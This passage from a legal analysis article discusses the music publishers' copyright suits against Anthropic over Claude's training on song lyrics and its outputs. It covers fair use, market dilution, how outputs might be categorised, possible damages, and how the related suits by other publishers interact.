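Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, said that training is transformative and leads to new content, and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model. She had good reason to mention other models, since under the widespread-use test in *Campbell*, evidence that publishers had lost licences because of a rival's chatbot could count against Anthropic too. This is difficult for Anthropic, which has full records only of its own model.

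Her other point could help either side. New content counts as a public benefit when a judge considers the purpose of training, and Anthropic has argued that copyright exists to benefit the public rather than authors, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). But Oppenheim says the same content will crowd the market. Judge Lee could accept both descriptions and would then have to decide which matters more.

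### Why a fair-use ruling on mash-ups would matter

Law360 reported that the hearing lasted all day and that Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's argument that training was fair use. She also said mash-up lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

The remark about mash-ups is a little surprising, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair-use defence for one in *ComicMix*. But Judge Lee could follow that decision and still find some reworkings fair. The *ComicMix* book was a commercial product that did not parody Dr. Seuss and was aimed at the same graduation-gift market as the original. That is quite different from asking Claude to combine two songs for a friend's party. Some mash-ups also comment on their sources, for instance by setting lines from a patriotic song against lines from a protest song.

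Much depends on whose use she considers. The person at the party is making a private joke, but Anthropic runs a business that supplies reworkings to anyone who asks, which is closer to what ComicMix did. The dispute over whether Anthropic or the user makes each output therefore affects the fair-use question as well as who is liable.

If Judge Lee found that mash-ups are fair use, the publishers would need the dilution theory more. They currently describe reworkings as infringements that replace remix licences and similar deals. But a fair-use mash-up is lawful, so to count its market effect against Anthropic's training, the publishers would have to argue that competition from lawful works counts, as they already do for new lyrics.

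Her question about dividing the case is practical because the publishers allege infringement of 499 songs at three stages, and deciding each song at each stage would mean 1,497 separate rulings. The lawyers have to group them, and could do so by stage, by kind of output, by version of Claude, or by whether Claude gave the answer before or after Anthropic strengthened its guardrails. The publishers have a copied lyric for every song but reworkings from only dozens of prompts, so a ruling on reworkings might not cover most of the songs.

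### 30 October: "slippery" arguments and unclear categories

Nine days later, according to Law360, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" about not getting clear answers on the categories of output.

Neither hearing safely predicts the outcome, though the first on its own might suggest that Anthropic will win and the second that it will lose. Judges often press hardest on an argument they are thinking of accepting, to test it. At the *Kadrey* hearing, Judge Chhabria repeatedly asked about AI content flooding the market, and then ruled for Meta. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes from that case that a defendant can win at summary judgment even when the judge is sceptical of its conduct.

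Anthropic's position shifts in one respect, which might explain the word "slippery", though this is a guess. Anthropic attributes the output to the user when Claude recites a lyric, but cites the benefits of Claude's outputs to science and business when explaining why it trained Claude.

The publishers' categories are not much clearer. PayAuthors summarises their motion as covering reproduced lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes. Calling new lyrics "substitutes" assumes that they replace the publishers' songs, which the publishers have to show.

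Even with agreed names, some answers would be hard to place, as these invented examples show.

| What the user asks for | Likely category | Market it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| The words to "White Christmas" | Copy | Licensed lyric sites |
| A correction of the spelling in a lyric the user has pasted in | Copy, but of words the user already had | Probably none |
| A Spanish translation of "Halo" | Reworking | Licensed translations |
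| "White Christmas" rewritten for an office party | Reworking, possibly a parody | Licensed adaptations, if the user would have bought one |
| A wedding song in the style of Beyoncé | New lyric, unless Claude borrows lines | Commissions and streaming, under the dilution theory |

Software that looks for matching words would get two of these wrong. It would flag the spelling correction, which does no harm to a lyric site, and miss the translation, which shares almost no words with the original. The Copyright Act lists translations as derivative works. Translations matter because the publishers say that Claude's real users asked for them.

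The categories matter to the fourth factor because each requires different proof. For a copy, the publishers can point to the lyric site that a user no longer visits. For a reworking, they must show that a user would otherwise have bought a licence. For a new lyric, they need both the dilution theory and evidence that training on lyrics increased the competition. If the lawyers cannot say which outputs belong in which category, Judge Lee cannot tell which claims are supported by the count of nearly 120,000 requests or by the other evidence.

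The judge could ask both sides to read the same random sample of Claude's answers, sort them into categories separately and report where they disagree. A sample of 400 would give each category's share to within about five percentage points. The disagreements might be more useful to her than the percentages, because they would show whether the sides dispute the facts or only the labels.

### How the ruling could differ for each kind of output

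An output that copies lyrics can be both an infringement in its own right and evidence of what training does to the market. New lyrics that reproduce nothing can only be evidence of that market effect, so Judge Lee has no reason to decide whether each of them is fair use.

She could therefore rule that training was fair but that giving out "American Pie" was not. The publishers could then claim the same range of statutory damages as if they had also won on training, because the Copyright Act allows one award per work, however many times the defendant infringed it. The usual minimum is $750 per work and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000, so the range for 499 songs is about $374,000 to $75 million. A jury might choose a lower figure if Anthropic infringed only through Claude's answers, though, and the publishers would get nothing for those answers if Judge Lee decided that the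 users made the copies.

The bigger difference would be in what Anthropic had to do next. If it lost only on copies, it could keep training on lyrics as long as its guardrails worked, but a loss on training might mean it needed training licences or had to leave the publishers' lyrics out of future models.

Reworkings are the least suited to a single ruling because a parody and a greeting card might use the same chorus, and Judge Lee could reasonably find that only the parody is fair use. She might rule on the clearest examples and leave the others for trial.

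On new lyrics, she could accept or reject the dilution theory. If she accepted it, she could still find the publishers' evidence too thin, as Judge Chhabria did with the authors' evidence, or send the facts to a jury. She could also leave the theory undecided. If she thought the copies alone harmed the market for lyrics enough to defeat fair use, she would not need to decide whether new lyrics harmed it further. If she found a dispute about the copies that only a jury could resolve, she could deny both sides summary judgment on fair use and leave dilution for later.

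### The second suit and its November dismissal

The publishers filed their second suit on 28 January 2026, against Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. It concerns where Anthropic got some of its training text. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) says the publishers allege that the defendants downloaded books of lyrics and sheet music from LibGen and PiLiMi, two online collections of pirated books. The defendants allegedly used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file usually also send pieces of it to others.

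The publishers are seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). That comes to about $150,000 a work, the maximum for wilful infringement.

In August, Anthropic and Amodei asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains that Amodei challenged the claim that he had personally infringed through the downloads. Anthropic challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and copyright management information (details such as a song's title, author and owner). The publishers called these "thin challenges" in their reply, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

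On 4 November the judge dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported. The publishers had already amended the complaint twice. Because the August motions challenged only parts of the suit, the claims that Anthropic itself downloaded pirated songbooks and trained Claude on them probably survive. The dismissal has no bearing on market harm, because a judge does not weigh evidence about sales at that stage.

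But it could make dilution more important in the second suit than in the first. If the publishers cannot revive the claim about outputs, they will have less chance to argue that Claude's copies replace licensed lyrics. Their argument that training harmed the market would then rest mainly on new lyrics and lost training licences.

The publishers may not need to prove market dilution to win their claim about pirated songbooks, because in *Bartz* Anthropic lost on its pirated library even though it won on training. It later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. At that rate, 20,000 works would cost it $60 million, a fiftieth of what the publishers are asking for. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria instead considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for. A judge who did that here would have to consider the market effects of training, possibly including dilution,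 before deciding whether the downloads were fair use.

### Sony, Warner Chappell and the effect of a finding on dilution

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026. They allege it took lyrics and sheet music by scraping websites, using existing datasets and "destructively scanning" printed copies, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Destructive scanning usually means cutting the pages out of a book and scanning them. Judge Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic could do this with books it had bought, because the digital copy replaced the paper one. If another judge agreed, that part of the suit would depend heavily on whether Anthropic could train on the scans.

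An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the suit was "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". Oppenheim and Zebrak represents Sony and Warner, as well as the publishers in the first two suits. BMG and Round Hill Music had also sued, using other lawyers, bringing the total to five music suits by the start of September. A music holding company filed another in October, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. The News International reports that Judge Lee's decision will probably also influence dozens of suits by authors, news outlets and visual artists against AI companies.

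A ruling in the first case could bind some of these plaintiffs but not others. Once a judgment is final, a party that lost on an issue generally cannot argue it again in another case. If Judge Lee held that lawful competition never counts as market harm, and Anthropic won the first case on that ground, Universal, Concord and ABKCO probably could not argue the theory again in their second suit. Sony and Warner would not be bound, because they are not parties to the first case, even though they share a law firm with the publishers that are. They would still have to persuade their own judge to disagree with her.

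Anthropic is in a riskier position because it is the defendant in every case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed judges to stop a defendant from relitigating an issue it had already lost against someone else. If Anthropic lost on dilution in the first case, Sony and Warner could ask for the same finding without proving it themselves. Anthropic could object that the songs, the versions of Claude and the market evidence were different, and a judge would have some discretion.

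If Judge Lee ruled that dilution counts but that these publishers had not proved it, Anthropic's victory would be smaller than it looked. Complete Music Update says that Judge Chhabria gave copyright owners a "toolkit" in *Kadrey* and that the publishers are now using it. Judge Lee could give plaintiffs in later suits similar guidance by explaining what was missing. If she wanted to know what people did with Claude's lyrics, Sony and Warner could ask Anthropic for a sample of user records chosen to show this.

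The later plaintiffs also have more songs. If Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics to a million songs, the 20,000 works in the second suit would be 2% of them, compared with 0.05% for the 499. If Sony and Warner's "tens of thousands" means 50,000, their share would be 5%. Removing 5% of the lyrics might still make little difference to a new jingle Claude writes, but these large publishers own many popular songs, which appear more often in text from the web. The larger suits would therefore have a somewhat better chance if a judge compared Claude with a version trained on everything except the plaintiffs' songs. If the judge compared it with a version trained without any unlicensed lyrics, the number of songs in each suit would hardly matter.

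The losing side could appeal to the Ninth Circuit after a final judgment, or sooner if Judge Lee and the appeals court allowed it. Early appeals are possible when a case depends on a legal question with substantial grounds for disagreement, which is how *Ross* reached the Third Circuit. Dilution would be a good candidate because *Bartz* and *Kadrey* conflict on it. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind all the federal trial courts in California, including those hearing the suits by Sony and Warner, by BMG, and by the publishers.
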